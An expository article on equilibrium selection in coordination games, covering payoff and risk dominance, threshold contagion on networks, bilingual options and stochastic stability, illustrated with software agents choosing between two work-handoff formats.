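# Equilibrium selection in network coordination games and the conventions AI agents adopt

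## Conventions, coordination games and what a selection rule is

A convention is one of several workable ways of doing something, which each agent prefers to follow when enough others do. Examples include driving on the right, units of measurement and file formats. Game theorists study conventions through coordination games, in which each player's best reply is to match the other's action, so there is more than one stable outcome. The problem of equilibrium selection is to explain which stable outcome a population reaches. It arises for people, firms and, more recently, populations of AI agents that work with one another.

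Suppose, for example, that a population of software agents hand work to each other in one of two formats, A or B. Format A is richer but works only if both agents use it, while B works modestly well whatever the partner uses. When two agents meet, each earns 5 if both use A and 3 if both use B. If one uses A and the other uses B, the agent using A earns 0 and the agent using B earns 3.

| Payoff to the agent | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
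|---|---|---|
| Agent uses A | 5 | 0 |
| Agent uses B | 3 | 3 |

An agent's best response, or best reply, is the action with the highest payoff given what the others do. The best response to A is A (5 rather than 3), and the best response to B is B (3 rather than 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else, so nobody gains by changing alone. Both agents choosing A is one equilibrium, and both choosing B is another. In a third, each agent picks A at random 60% of the time. This equilibrium is fragile because A becomes strictly better if its probability rises slightly above 60%, and B becomes strictly better if it falls slightly below.

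Van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium* that a theory that tells rational players what to do must recommend a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player who knew the theory would have a reason to depart from it. Both A and B meet this requirement. Each is also a strict equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates alone is worse off. Van Damme notes that strict equilibria pass every test of this kind that theorists had proposed, so choosing between A and B requires some other criterion.

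### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One candidate selection rule is to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which gives every player more than the other equilibrium does. Each player gets 5 when everyone chooses A and 3 when everyone chooses B, so A is payoff-dominant.

The other candidate rule compares how much an agent loses by switching alone. An agent that switches from A to B while its partner stays with A drops from 5 to 3, a loss of 2. An agent that switches from B to A while its partner stays with B drops from 3 to 0, a loss of 3. In a symmetric game with two actions, the action with the larger loss is risk-dominant, which here is B. Equivalently, if the partner is equally likely to use either format, A yields 2.5 on average and B yields 3, so B is the better reply.

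The two losses also determine what share of an agent's partners must use a format before it is worth using. If a share *p* of its partners use A, the agent earns 5*p* on average from A and 3 from B. A is at least as good when 5*p* ≥ 3, so A's adoption threshold is 60% and B's is the remaining 40%. In Van Damme's general formula, the threshold for A is the loss from leaving B divided by the sum of the two losses, here 3/(2 + 3). The risk-dominant action always has a threshold below one half.

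Thresholds can be much more lopsided than this. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game where two language-model agents each choose between making a query, at a cost of 0.10, and working locally. Each earns 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both work locally. If only one queries, it gets −0.10 and its partner gets 0.50. Querying together is payoff-dominant, but an agent that switches away from it alone loses only 0.05, while one that switches away from joint local work loses 0.45. An agent should therefore query only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will. Payoff dominance compares equilibria, not just outcomes. If a query cost 0.20, both agents would still earn more by querying together (0.45 each) than by both working locally, but each could gain by switching to local work, so joint querying would no longer be an equilibrium and could not be payoff-dominant.

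An agent that compares the expected payoffs of its own two actions responds to what it would lose by leaving a convention, not to what the convention's members earn, which is a reason to rank conventions by that loss. Suppose every agent in the formats example also loses 3 whenever its *partner* uses A, say because work in that format takes longer to read. Two agents on A now earn 2 each, two on B still earn 3 each, and B has become payoff-dominant. But an agent's own choice doesn't affect the deduction, so it still loses 2 by leaving A and 3 by leaving B, and the thresholds are still 60% and 40%. The agent will therefore behave identically in the two games, although the payoff-dominant convention differs. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, the economists who introduced risk dominance, made this invariance one of the axioms from which they derived it.

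Another argument for risk dominance starts from doubt about the payoffs. Van Damme describes a model that he developed with Carlsson, which can be applied to the formats. Suppose B's payoff is *x* instead of exactly 3, and each agent observes *x* with a slight, separate error. An agent that sees a value clearly above 5 will use B whatever it expects its partner to do, and one that sees a value clearly below 0 will use A. An agent that sees a value just under 5 knows that its partner may well have seen one above 5 and be certain to use B, so it uses B too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower values, and similar reasoning favours A from 0 upwards. The two lines of reasoning meet at *x* = 2.5, where an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to use either format. At 3, therefore, both agents use B, even though both are almost certain that they would get more if they both used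 A.

### When the criteria agree and when both fall silent

The criteria conflict only because B is safer. Suppose that both sides get 0 from any mismatch, because a receiver rejects work in the wrong format, and that the payoffs from matching stay the same. A player who leaves A alone now loses 5, and one who leaves B alone loses 3. The threshold for A falls to 3/8, or 37.5%, so A is now risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

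If both conventions pay 5 and mismatches still pay 0, each threshold is 50%, deviating from either convention loses the same amount, and neither criterion selects one. *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2018) gives the example of which side of the road to drive on. Left and right are equivalent, and countries have settled on different sides. Tossing a coin treats the two options alike and is also an equilibrium, but agents who did so would match only half the time. Something outside the payoffs can break the tie. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) models this by giving each equilibrium a salience score, and defines a focal point as an equilibrium with the highest score. A format might be more salient because the documentation lists it first, even if it pays no more than its rival.

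### The game on a network

Agents rarely deal with everyone, so the network version of the game treats each agent as a node and links those that work together. An agent must use one format with all its neighbours. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, add up an agent's payoffs over its links, which turns the choice into a threshold rule. An agent with *d* neighbours, *m* of them on A, earns 5*m* from A and 3*d* from B, so it does best on A when *m*/*d* is at least 60%. Since neighbours come in whole numbers, the required share can be higher. An agent with five neighbours needs three of them on A, but an agent with four also needs three, or 75%.

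Everyone using A is an equilibrium on any network, because each agent earns 5 per neighbour and would earn only 3 per neighbour by switching. Everyone using B is also an equilibrium, because a lone switcher would go from 3 per neighbour to nothing. Tomassini and Pestelacci state this as a theorem for coordination games on every network, and add that if all agents are linked to each other, there are no other equilibria in which each agent sticks to one format. An agent is not its own neighbour, so in a fully linked group that uses both formats, an agent on B has one more neighbour using A than an agent on A does. If the agents on A have no reason to switch, the agents on B would therefore gain by switching to A. When some links are missing, different parts of the network can settle on different formats.

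### Lewis on convention

The link between conventions and coordination games goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his 1969 account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis counts a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation as a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone must also prefer that all conform, provided that at least all but one do, and the same would have been true of some alternative regularity. This alternative makes the convention arbitrary. All of these conditions have to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that the others know it, and so on.

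Read literally, Lewis's definition excludes format B. If all agents but one use B, the definition requires the others to prefer that the last one join them, but they have no such preference because an agent on B earns 3 whatever its partner does. Seumas Miller draws the same conclusion about Rousseau's stag hunt, a similarly structured game in which hunters can catch hares alone but a stag only together. Under Lewis's definition, hunting hares is not a possible convention. Miller accepts that result as intuitive, but he objects to the requirement that a convention have an alternative that could also be a convention. Hunting stag, the counterpart of format A, seems to him a possible convention even though hunting hares is not. For equilibrium selection, it is simplest to require only that each agent prefer to follow the practice itself when enough others do. Both formats then qualify, as they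 should, since an agent stays on B to avoid the loss it would incur by switching.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a solution is to emerge and persist. Theories of equilibrium selection are meant to provide those likelihoods.

Following a convention is in each person's immediate interest once others follow it, but following a social norm, such as a norm of cooperation, usually is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), a norm therefore also depends on people believing that others expect them to conform and, sometimes, will punish them if they do not.

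### What "choosing a selection rule" can mean

A revision rule is the rule by which an agent changes its action after seeing what others do. The simplest is myopic best response, in which an agent revising its action chooses the one with the highest payoff given the others' current choices. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) points out that under this rule, a population stops changing exactly when it is in a Nash equilibrium, so all-A and all-B both remain possible outcomes.

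A selection rule is a criterion for picking one of several equilibria as the predicted outcome. Theorists usually derive it from a revision rule. For instance, they may select the state that keeps positive long-run probability as mistakes become rarer (stochastic stability), or the state that maximizes a potential function, which rises or falls with the payoff of whichever agent changes its action. Payoff dominance compares outcomes directly and is not derived from a revision rule.

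"Choosing a selection rule" may describe what a theorist does. Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that would recommend a single equilibrium in every game, whatever the context. In their 1988 book they ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, so their theory recommends A. Van Damme finds their arguments for this ranking "not fully convincing". One reason for doubt is that a player can agree that everyone would be better off on A and still doubt that the partner will use it. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, proposed a different criterion, which estimates the probability of each equilibrium from the strength of the players' incentives. Theories can therefore recommend different solutions for the same game and players. Players also do not reliably do what the criteria recommend. In the experiment behind *Why Do Experimental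 Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but only half of the subjects chose the corresponding action.

A criterion could still matter if all the players knew it and expected one another to act on it, which is roughly what Harsanyi and Selten had in mind. But it would then be part of the players' revision rule, because it would work by changing how they choose.

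The agents' revision rule can affect the outcome even when payoffs are fixed. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, vary only how agents weigh uncertain payoffs when they revise. In the long run, strongly risk-seeking agents end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium (format A), and strongly risk-averse agents end up at the equilibrium whose action has the best worst case (format B). Memory and randomness also matter. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, finds that on large random networks, agents who revise with little randomness can get stuck in one of a huge number of poorly coordinated equilibria, although full coordination is the long-run prediction when mistakes are rare.

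An operator who sets the agents up can influence the outcome in more ways. Choosing the model or its instructions changes the revision rule. Choosing a default format changes the starting point. If every agent begins on A and revises by best response, they all stay on A because all their neighbours use it. The operator can also change the payoffs. Suppose half the agents use each format and any agent can meet any other. With the original payoffs, the share on A is below the 60% threshold, so best response moves the population to B. If the operator makes receivers reject mismatched work, the threshold drops to 37.5% and the same population moves to A.

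All of these calculations assume a known payoff table. Most experiments on language-model agents provide one by awarding points for matching in the prompt. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) points out that deployed agents often have no such score. In its example, a firm tells a procurement agent to "get a good deal", but the agent also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. How it weighs the two depends on its instructions and training. No table gives the adoption threshold for such an agent, so an operator who wants to know it has to measure it from the agent's behavior.

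## Best response without mistakes: thresholds, clusters and starting positions

Suppose agents revise their formats one at a time by myopic best response, without mistakes, and switch only if they gain by it. In the running example, the adoption thresholds are 60% for A and 40% for B.

On a finite network this process always reaches an equilibrium and stops. To see why, we can score the whole population: 2 points for each link between two A users, 3 for each link between two B users, and 0 for each mismatched link. Suppose an agent with *d* neighbours, *m* of them on A, switches from B to A. The switch creates *m* links worth 2 points each and removes the points from *d* − *m* links worth 3 each, so the score changes by 2*m* − 3(*d* − *m*), or 5*m* − 3*d*. The agent's own payoff changes by the same amount. Every switch therefore raises the score by at least 1, and since the score can never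 exceed three times the number of links, the switching must eventually stop. The score is a potential function, and *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (Penna and Viennot, 2016) sets out the same argument for every game that has one.

The equilibrium the process reaches can depend on who revises first. If two linked agents start with one on A and the other on B, the first to revise switches to match the other, and both stay there. They end on B if the A user revises first and on A if the B user does.

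The process can also stop with both formats in use. Suppose there are two teams of five agents, with every member of a team linked to every other and a single link joining the teams. If one team starts on A and the other on B, nobody switches, because even the two agents who are linked across teams have four of their five neighbours in their own team. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) gives the general condition. For these two formats, it requires every A user to have at least 60% of its neighbours on A and every B user to have at least 40% on B.

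### Spreading from a small group

Because best response allows so many outcomes, Morris asks only whether best responses alone can spread a convention from a small group to a whole population that starts with a different one. Morris assumes an infinite population in which each agent has a limited number of neighbours, and counts any finite group as small. The adoption threshold depends on the payoffs. A network's contagion threshold, which depends on the network's shape, is the highest adoption threshold at which a convention can spread from some finite group to everyone.

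On a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so B's 40% threshold requires one neighbour on B and A's 60% threshold requires both on A. Suppose two adjacent agents use B and all the others use A. Neither of the two goes back to A, because each has a neighbour on B. The agents on either side of them also have one neighbour on B, so they switch when their turn comes, and B continues to spread around the ring in this way. On a ring of 1,000 agents, B takes over after 998 switches. A single B user might not be enough, because it would return to A if it revised before its neighbours did. A block of A users on a ring of B users shrinks, because the agents at its ends have only one neighbour on A. Morris uses an endless line instead of a ring and finds a contagion threshold of one half.

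On a square grid where each agent has four neighbours, an agent uses B if at least two of its neighbours do, and A if at least three do. Any finite group fits inside a rectangle, and an agent just outside a rectangle has only one neighbour in it. A convention can therefore spread beyond the rectangle only if one neighbour in four is enough, so the contagion threshold is one quarter and neither format can spread. A two-by-two block of B users still survives among A users, because each member has two neighbours using B. A block of A users among B users dissolves whatever its size, because its corner agents have only two neighbours using A, and once they switch, new corners form.

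Morris calculates the threshold for several other networks. B can spread on some of them, while A cannot spread on any.

| Network | Contagion threshold | Can B (40%) spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours | 1/2 | Yes |
| Grid, four neighbours | 1/4 | No |
| Grid, eight neighbours (diagonals included) | 3/8 | No |
| Grid, all 24 agents within two steps in each direction | 5/12 | Yes |
| Hierarchy, one superior and two subordinates each | 1/3 | No |

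A convention spreads more easily when an agent's neighbours are also one another's neighbours, because several recent adopters can then influence the same undecided agent. Having more neighbours does not by itself make spreading harder, as the three grids show. Morris proves that the threshold is close to one half when two conditions hold. The number of agents within *k* steps of a given agent must grow more slowly than exponentially in *k*, and agents far from the starting group must all have roughly the same share of their neighbours on the side nearer to it. The hierarchy fails the first condition, because each level has twice as many agents as the one above, and the four-neighbour grid fails the second. A convention that travels fast stalls because it reaches agents who have few links to one another.

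A few distant links do little to hinder contagion if most links are local. Suppose each agent on a line has links to the 20 nearest agents on each side, and also to one superior and two subordinates in a hierarchy laid over the line. The number of agents within reach now grows exponentially with the number of steps, but by Morris's formula the contagion threshold is still at least 20/43, or about 47%, and B spreads.

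### Cohesive groups and the limit of one half

A convention stops spreading when it reaches a group of agents that deal mostly with each other. Morris calls a group *p*-cohesive if every member has at least a share *p* of its neighbours inside the group. If B is spreading, a group of A users in which every member has more than 60% of its neighbours inside will never switch. The first member to switch would have to do so while all its neighbours inside the group still used A, but then fewer than 40% of its neighbours could be using B, which is too few to give it a reason to switch. On the four-neighbour grid, all the agents on one side of a straight line form such a group, because even those along the edge have three of their four neighbours inside.

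Easley and Kleinberg also prove the converse, that only a cohesive group can stop B from spreading. If B stops before reaching everyone, each remaining A user must have fewer than 40% of its neighbours on B, so the remaining A users form a group that is more than 60% cohesive. An operator who wants to restart a stalled convention can either lower its adoption threshold or convert agents inside the group, but the choice of agent matters. In Easley and Kleinberg's 17-agent example, converting either of two members of a resisting group restarts the spread, while converting either of two others has no further effect.

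No network has a contagion threshold above one half. Easley and Kleinberg prove this by counting mixed links, those that join a user of the new convention, A, to a non-user. Suppose agents switch to A only when at least 60% of their neighbours use it and, to give A its best chance, never switch back. An agent that switches then has more links to users than to non-users. Its links to users stop being mixed and its links to non-users become mixed, so the total falls by at least one. A finite group starts with a finite number of mixed links. If that number is 20, A can recruit at most 20 more agents, whatever the network's structure.

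A convention can therefore spread from a finite group only if its adoption threshold is one half or less. This rules out A on every network, even though everyone would earn more if all used it. Risk dominance is nearly necessary for this kind of spread but not sufficient, since B is risk-dominant and still cannot spread on the four-neighbour grid. Morris also shows that on networks whose reach grows slowly, a low contagion threshold lets conventions coexist over a wide range of payoffs. On the four-neighbour grid, two conventions can coexist whenever their adoption thresholds lie between 25% and 75%, as those of A and B do. On a line, they can coexist only if both thresholds are exactly 50%, because an agent at the boundary between them has one neighbour using each convention.

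### Scattered starts and random networks

The grid result depends on the B users starting in one place. Suppose the payoffs, network and revision rule stay the same, but each agent starts on B with some fixed probability, however small. A large enough grid then contains many separate blocks of B users. An A user between two blocks can have one neighbour in each, giving it the two B neighbours it needs to switch, so blocks that could not grow alone can merge. Lee and Valentinyi (2000), in *Interactive contagion*, prove that from random starts of this kind, a large enough population whose members interact with their nearest neighbours ends up on the risk-dominant convention with probability 1.

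Scattered links have a different effect from scattered starting positions. *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (Lelarge, 2010) studies large networks in which each agent has a given number of neighbours, its degree, and those neighbours are chosen at random. Such networks contain few short loops, so a spreading convention usually reaches an agent through only one neighbour. With an adoption threshold *q*, one neighbour is enough to make an agent adopt only if the agent's degree is below 1/*q*. An agent of degree *r* that adopts can then pass the convention to its other *r* − 1 neighbours.

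The spread continues only if each new adopter recruits more than one other agent on average. If *p*<sub>r</sub> is the share of agents with degree *r*, Lelarge's condition is that the sum of *r*(*r* − 1)*p*<sub>r</sub> over all degrees below 1/*q* exceeds the average degree. For B, 1/*q* is 2.5, so only agents of degree two contribute, and the sum is 2*p*<sub>2</sub>. The average degree is at least that large, because it includes 2*p*<sub>2</sub> plus the terms for all other degrees. B therefore cannot spread from a few randomly chosen agents on any network of this type. The contagion threshold is at most one third if the network has a large connected part. It is 1/*r* if every agent has *r* neighbours, with *r* at least three. It is at most one quarter if each pair of agents is linked with the same probability, and at most one ninth on the heavy-tailed networks that Lelarge examines, where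 a few agents have very many links.

Too few or too many links can stop a convention from spreading. With too few, it travels along thin chains of agents and stops at the first well-connected one. With too many, most agents need several adopting neighbours before they switch. On a network where each pair of agents is equally likely to be linked, a convention with a 15% threshold can spread widely from a small start when the average degree is between just over 1 and about 7.5. Near the upper limit, almost every attempt fails, but a rare one reaches nearly the whole connected population. An established convention could therefore survive many small disturbances and then give way to another that looked no different from the rest. Lelarge finds that outside this range, permanent adopters must make up some minimum share of the population before their separate cascades join up and get past the well-connected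 agents.

Well-connected agents can resist a new convention when one is already established, and they can also help establish a poor one when none exists yet. In *The Network Dynamics of Social and Technological Conventions*, Becker (2020) simulated 1,000 agents with an average of 20 neighbours each. Every agent began with its own convention, and the conventions had different payoffs. Agents mostly made best responses, with a 10% chance of copying a random neighbour instead, and removing that chance did not change the pattern of results. When links were spread evenly, the population settled on the best available convention in about 70% of runs. When a few agents held most of the links, it did so in only about 15%, because the conventions those agents started with had an advantage regardless of payoff. On regular lattices, the best convention won in more than 99% of runs.

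### Revising at the same time

The argument that best response settles down assumes that agents take turns. If the two linked agents from before, one on A and one on B, revise simultaneously, both will switch. The A user expects to raise its payoff from 0 to 3, and the B user expects to raise its payoff from 3 to 5. They are still mismatched afterward, so they switch back in the next round, and the cycle repeats forever. Morris describes the same cycle on a line where users of the two conventions alternate. The potential function no longer guarantees progress because each agent calculates its gain assuming the other won't switch.

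Random timing breaks the cycle. If each agent independently revises with probability *p* in each round, the pair settles as soon as exactly one of them revises, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) per round. This takes two rounds on average if *p* is one half. It takes about 50 if *p* is 99%, because both agents nearly always revise together, or if *p* is 1%, because usually neither revises. The pair is equally likely to settle on A or on B, regardless of the two formats' payoffs.

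In larger networks, an agent with many neighbours is more likely to move at the same time as one of them, so agents have to activate less often. Penna and Viennot study the case where all conventions give the same payoff. Let d be the largest number of neighbours any agent has. If the activation probability is below 1/d by some fixed margin, the expected time to reach equilibrium grows at most in proportion to the number of mismatched links at the start. If the probability is set without regard to d, the time can grow exponentially. A designer who wants agents to settle quickly therefore needs to know roughly how many neighbours the most connected agent has.

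Morris shows that the timing of revisions does not alter the contagion thresholds, as long as agents switch only to best responses and keep getting chances to revise. A convention below the threshold spreads from some finite group whatever the order of revision, and one above it never does.

### Using both conventions

Agents can often avoid the choice by supporting both formats. Suppose this reduces an agent's payoff by *e* per partner, and the agent uses A with every partner that supports it and B with the rest. It then earns 5 − *e* from each partner that supports A and 3 − *e* from each partner that supports only B.

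If the ring has a block of A users among B users, an agent at the boundary has one neighbour on each format. It earns 5 in total from A, 6 from B and 8 − 2*e* from using both, so it uses both if *e* is below 1. The next agent on the B side then has one neighbour that uses both and one that uses B. The same three totals apply, so it adopts both as well. The first agent's neighbours can now both handle A, so it earns 10 from A alone and drops B to save 2*e*. A advances round the ring behind a moving strip of agents that use both. If *e* is above 1, nobody uses both and B advances instead.

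*Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option* (Oyama and Takahashi, 2010) derives the cost at which the outcome changes for every network, and for these payoffs it is also exactly 1. Below that cost, A can spread from a finite group on some networks and B can never displace A on any. Above it, the reverse holds. The limit of one half on spreading thus applies only when agents must choose a single convention. The option to support both formats lets the payoff-dominant convention spread, even though the payoffs of A and B are unchanged, because an agent that takes it no longer risks a mismatch. With other payoffs, each convention can spread on some networks over an intermediate range of costs. In the paper's example with payoffs of 11 and 10 for the two conventions, that range runs from about 1.67 to 2.11.

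Making it easier to use both does not always help a newcomer. Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues (2007), in *The role of compatibility in the diffusion of technologies through social networks*, found that in some cases an established technology survives only if the difficulty of adopting both lies in a narrow intermediate range. The variant in which receivers reject mismatched work shows how this can happen. On a ring, a boundary agent now earns 5 from A, 3 from B and 8 − 2*e* from both. If *e* is above 1.5, it switches straight to A, and A spreads. If *e* is below 1, A spreads behind a strip of agents that use both, as before. Between 1 and 1.5, the boundary agent uses both, so the agent beyond it can still exchange work in B with both its neighbours and avoids the mismatch that would otherwise have pushed it to A. It earns 6 by staying on B and less than 6 by adding A, so the spread stops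 there.

Goyal and Janssen (1997), in *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination*, also find coexistence at intermediate costs, and they compare local with well-mixed populations. In their example, 100 researchers choose between two electronic networks. The better network gives each party 10 when both use it, and the safer one gives each 8. In a mismatch, the user of the better network gets 4 and the other gets 7. When researchers on a line interact only with the two nearest colleagues on each side, the better network takes over if the extra cost of subscribing to both is below 0.5, the two coexist at a cost of 1, and the safer one takes over above 2, whether the better network starts with 10 users or 90. When anyone can meet anyone, the better network wins at any cost if it starts with 90 users, but only at an extra cost below about 0.3 if it starts with 10.

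## Rare mistakes and the selection of the risk-dominant convention

Under best response without mistakes, a well-mixed population that starts on either convention, A or B, stays on it forever. Two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* removed this dependence on the starting point by letting agents make occasional mistakes. Kandori, Mailath and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* and Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* used different models but reached the same result for games with two actions. In the long run, a large population in which mistakes are rare spends almost all of its time on the risk-dominant convention, which is B in the running example.

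### One long-run distribution

Suppose 100 well-mixed agents play the formats game in rounds. In each round, every agent has some chance of revising its choice by best response and a small probability ε of using the wrong format by mistake. The population's state is the number of agents using A, from 0 to 100.

Without mistakes, the population can never leave 0 or 100. Mistakes allow it to move from any state to any other, even if the chance is minute, because any group of agents might err in the same round. The next state depends only on the current one, so the process is a Markov chain. A Markov chain with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, has exactly one long-run distribution, which gives the share of time the population spends in each state over an unlimited run. This distribution is the same for every starting state.

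Let μ<sub>ε</sub>(*s*) be the long-run share of time spent in state *s* when the error probability is ε. The state *s* is stochastically stable if μ<sub>ε</sub>(*s*) approaches a positive number as ε goes to zero. Time goes to infinity first, with ε fixed, and then ε goes to zero. This order matters because if ε is zero from the start, the starting point again determines the outcome. In the survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, Weidenholzer (2010) points out that a stochastically stable state must be one where the mistake-free process can settle, but that many such states are stable only in the medium run and are not stochastically stable.

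### Counting mistakes

One can find the stochastically stable state without calculating the whole distribution, by listing the states where the mistake-free process can settle and comparing how many mistakes it takes to get from each to the others.

With 100 well-mixed agents, the list contains only all-A and all-B. Each agent has 99 potential partners, so an agent using B earns 3 × 99 = 297 in total. An agent using A earns 5 for each partner who also uses A, which comes to 5 × 60 = 300 with 60 such partners but only 295 with 59. Leaving all-B therefore takes 60 mistakes, after which the remaining B users gain by switching. Leaving all-A takes 40, because each remaining A user then has only 59 others on A and gains by switching to B.

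Both counts lead to the same state, with 60 agents on A and 40 on B, where every agent would gain by switching. If an agent on B revises first, 61 agents use A and the rest of the population follows. If an agent on A revises first, 59 use A and the population moves to B. Mistakes therefore only have to bring the population to a state from which best responses can complete the transition.

Even the modest difference between 60 and 40 has a very large effect on the long-run odds. Yildiz derives these odds in *Learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides, for a version in which all agents revise every round. Over a long run, the population must move from A to B as often as it moves from B to A. The ratio of time on B to time on A therefore equals the chance of leaving A in a given round divided by the chance of leaving B.

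To leading order, the chance of leaving A is ε<sup>40</sup> times the number of ways to choose 40 agents out of 100, and the chance of leaving B is ε<sup>60</sup> times the number of ways to choose 60. These counts are equal, because each choice of 40 agents leaves out the other 60, so they cancel and the odds in favour of B are 1/ε<sup>20</sup>. With a 1% error rate, the odds are 10<sup>40</sup> to 1. As ε approaches zero, the odds grow without limit, so all-B is the only stochastically stable state.

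In the original model of Kandori and colleagues, agents switch to whichever format currently earns more on average, which is closer to imitation than to best response. This hardly changes the number of mistakes needed to leave each convention. With 60 agents on A, each A user earns 295 in total while each B user earns 297, so leaving B takes 61 mistakes, and leaving A still takes 40.

The result requires a large enough population because mistakes come in whole numbers. In the running example with four agents, each agent has three potential partners and leaving either convention takes two mistakes, so both conventions are stochastically stable. Both are also stochastically stable with two agents, but B is the only stochastically stable convention with three agents or more than four.

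Mistakes can also favour the more rewarding convention. If receivers reject mismatched work and both sides get 0, leaving A takes 62 mistakes but leaving B takes only 38, so the population spends almost all of its time on A. Kandori and colleagues point out that when both actions have the same worst payoff, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the payoff-dominant one.

### Learning from a sample

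In Young's model, agents know much less. In each round, randomly chosen players choose a best reply to a sample of what others did in recent rounds. The state is now the record of recent plays. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) explains that if samples are small enough relative to the length of the record, and the game meets a condition that coordination games satisfy, the mistake-free process settles on a convention that everyone has followed throughout the record.

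Suppose each agent in the formats example sees nine plays from a much longer record. It uses A if at least six of the nine were A, and B if at least four were B. Six mistakes can therefore move the population from B to A, and four can move it from A to B, if later agents happen to sample them. The mistakes can occur in different rounds, as long as they are all in the record at the same time.

B is still the stochastically stable convention, but the number of mistakes needed to switch conventions now depends on the size of the sample rather than the size of the population. The odds in favour of B grow in proportion to 1/ε<sup>2</sup> instead of 1/ε<sup>20</sup>, so a tenfold cut in the error rate raises them about a hundredfold. When agents look at little evidence, fewer mistakes can move them out of either convention, and the odds favour the risk-dominant one much less strongly at any given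 error rate.

### More than two stable states

On a network, the mistake-free process can also settle with both formats in use. The two fully linked teams of five from the previous section, joined by a single link, have four stable states: both teams on A, both on B, and two in which the teams use different formats.

Moving a team from A to B takes two mistakes, because the other members then have at least two neighbours on B, and two is 50% of the neighbours of a member who has four. Moving a team from B to A takes three mistakes. If agents switch only when they gain, these counts hold whichever format the other team uses.

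Young's method works for any number of stable states. For each candidate, it involves choosing one step out of every other stable state so that all the steps eventually lead to the candidate, then adding up the mistakes those steps require. The candidate with the smallest total is stochastically stable. The total for all-B is 6, because moving from all-A to a mixed state, with one team on each format, takes two mistakes, and moving from each of the two mixed states to all-B takes two more. The total is 7 for each mixed state and 9 for all-A, so the method selects all-B.

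Ellison later devised a shortcut, which Weidenholzer uses throughout the survey. The radius of a stable state is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of its basin of attraction, the region from which best response leads back to it. The coradius is the number of mistakes needed to reach the state from the worst possible starting point. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the state is the only stochastically stable one. For the 100 well-mixed agents, all-B has a radius of 60 and a coradius of 40.

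The two teams show why the shortcut needs a refinement. All-B has a radius of 3, but reaching it from all-A takes four mistakes, so the simple comparison fails. The four mistakes need not happen together, though. After two of them, one team settles on B and can stay there for a long time before two more mistakes move the other team. A change that can pause halfway happens much more readily than one that requires all its mistakes at once. Ellison's modified coradius allows for this by subtracting the radius of each stable state along the way. The mixed state has a radius of 2, so the modified coradius is 4 − 2 = 2, which is below all-B's radius of 3.

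### Agents on a ring

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that the risk-dominant convention is still selected when agents interact with only a few neighbours. On a ring of 100 agents with two neighbours each, a single mistake can move the population from A to B if one of the mistaken agent's neighbours revises before it does.

Leaving B is much harder. Two adjacent B users are enough for B to spread, so mistakes have to break up every such pair. This takes at least 50 mistakes, one for every second agent, compared with 1 to leave A. In the well-mixed population, the corresponding numbers were 60 and 40.

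Weidenholzer gives the general argument for agents on a ring who have *k* neighbours on each side. A risk-dominant action is a best reply whenever half of an agent's neighbours use it, so a block of *k* adjacent users can spread, and *k* mistakes are enough to create one. A block of *k* + 1 cannot shrink, because each member has *k* neighbours inside it. Leaving the risk-dominant convention therefore takes at least one mistake for every *k* + 1 agents. With *N* agents, this is more than the *k* mistakes that are enough to reach the convention if *N* exceeds (*k* + 1)<sup>2</sup>. With *k* = 10, a ring of more than 121 agents is large enough.

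The ring and the well-mixed population thus select the same convention, but a fixed share of all agents must switch by mistake in the well-mixed population, while on the ring only enough agents to start a local block must do so. Because that number does not rise with the population, the switch happens far sooner on the ring when the population is large.

### Three or more actions

With two actions, counting mistakes amounts to comparing adoption thresholds, so it selects the risk-dominant convention. Young showed that in larger games, counting mistakes and risk dominance can select different conventions, and three formats are enough for this to happen.

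| Payoff to the agent | Partner uses X | Partner uses Y | Partner uses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses X | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent uses Y | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent uses Z | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Each format is a strict equilibrium when everyone uses it. Z is payoff-dominant and also risk-dominates X and Y in pairwise comparisons. An agent loses 3 by leaving Z for Y but only 2 by leaving Y for Z, and it loses 8 by leaving Z for X but only 6 by leaving X for Z.

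Nevertheless, Y is the stochastically stable convention. In a well-mixed population of 100, 38 mistakes are enough to move the population from Z to Y if the mistaken agents use X, whereas 60 are needed if they use Y. Each partner who uses X instead of Z lowers an agent's payoff from Z by 8, while Y earns 5 against either. With 38 of its 99 partners on X, an agent earns a total of 488 from Z and 495 from Y, so the Z users switch to Y, and the X users do too when they revise.

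Leaving Y takes at least 40 mistakes, and Y can be reached from X with 13. Its radius is 40, which exceeds its coradius of 38. The pairwise comparison gives the wrong answer because it covers only two formats, while mistakes can involve the third. Y is selected, although it has a lower payoff than Z and loses to Z in a direct comparison, because choosing Y yields at least 5 whatever the partner does.

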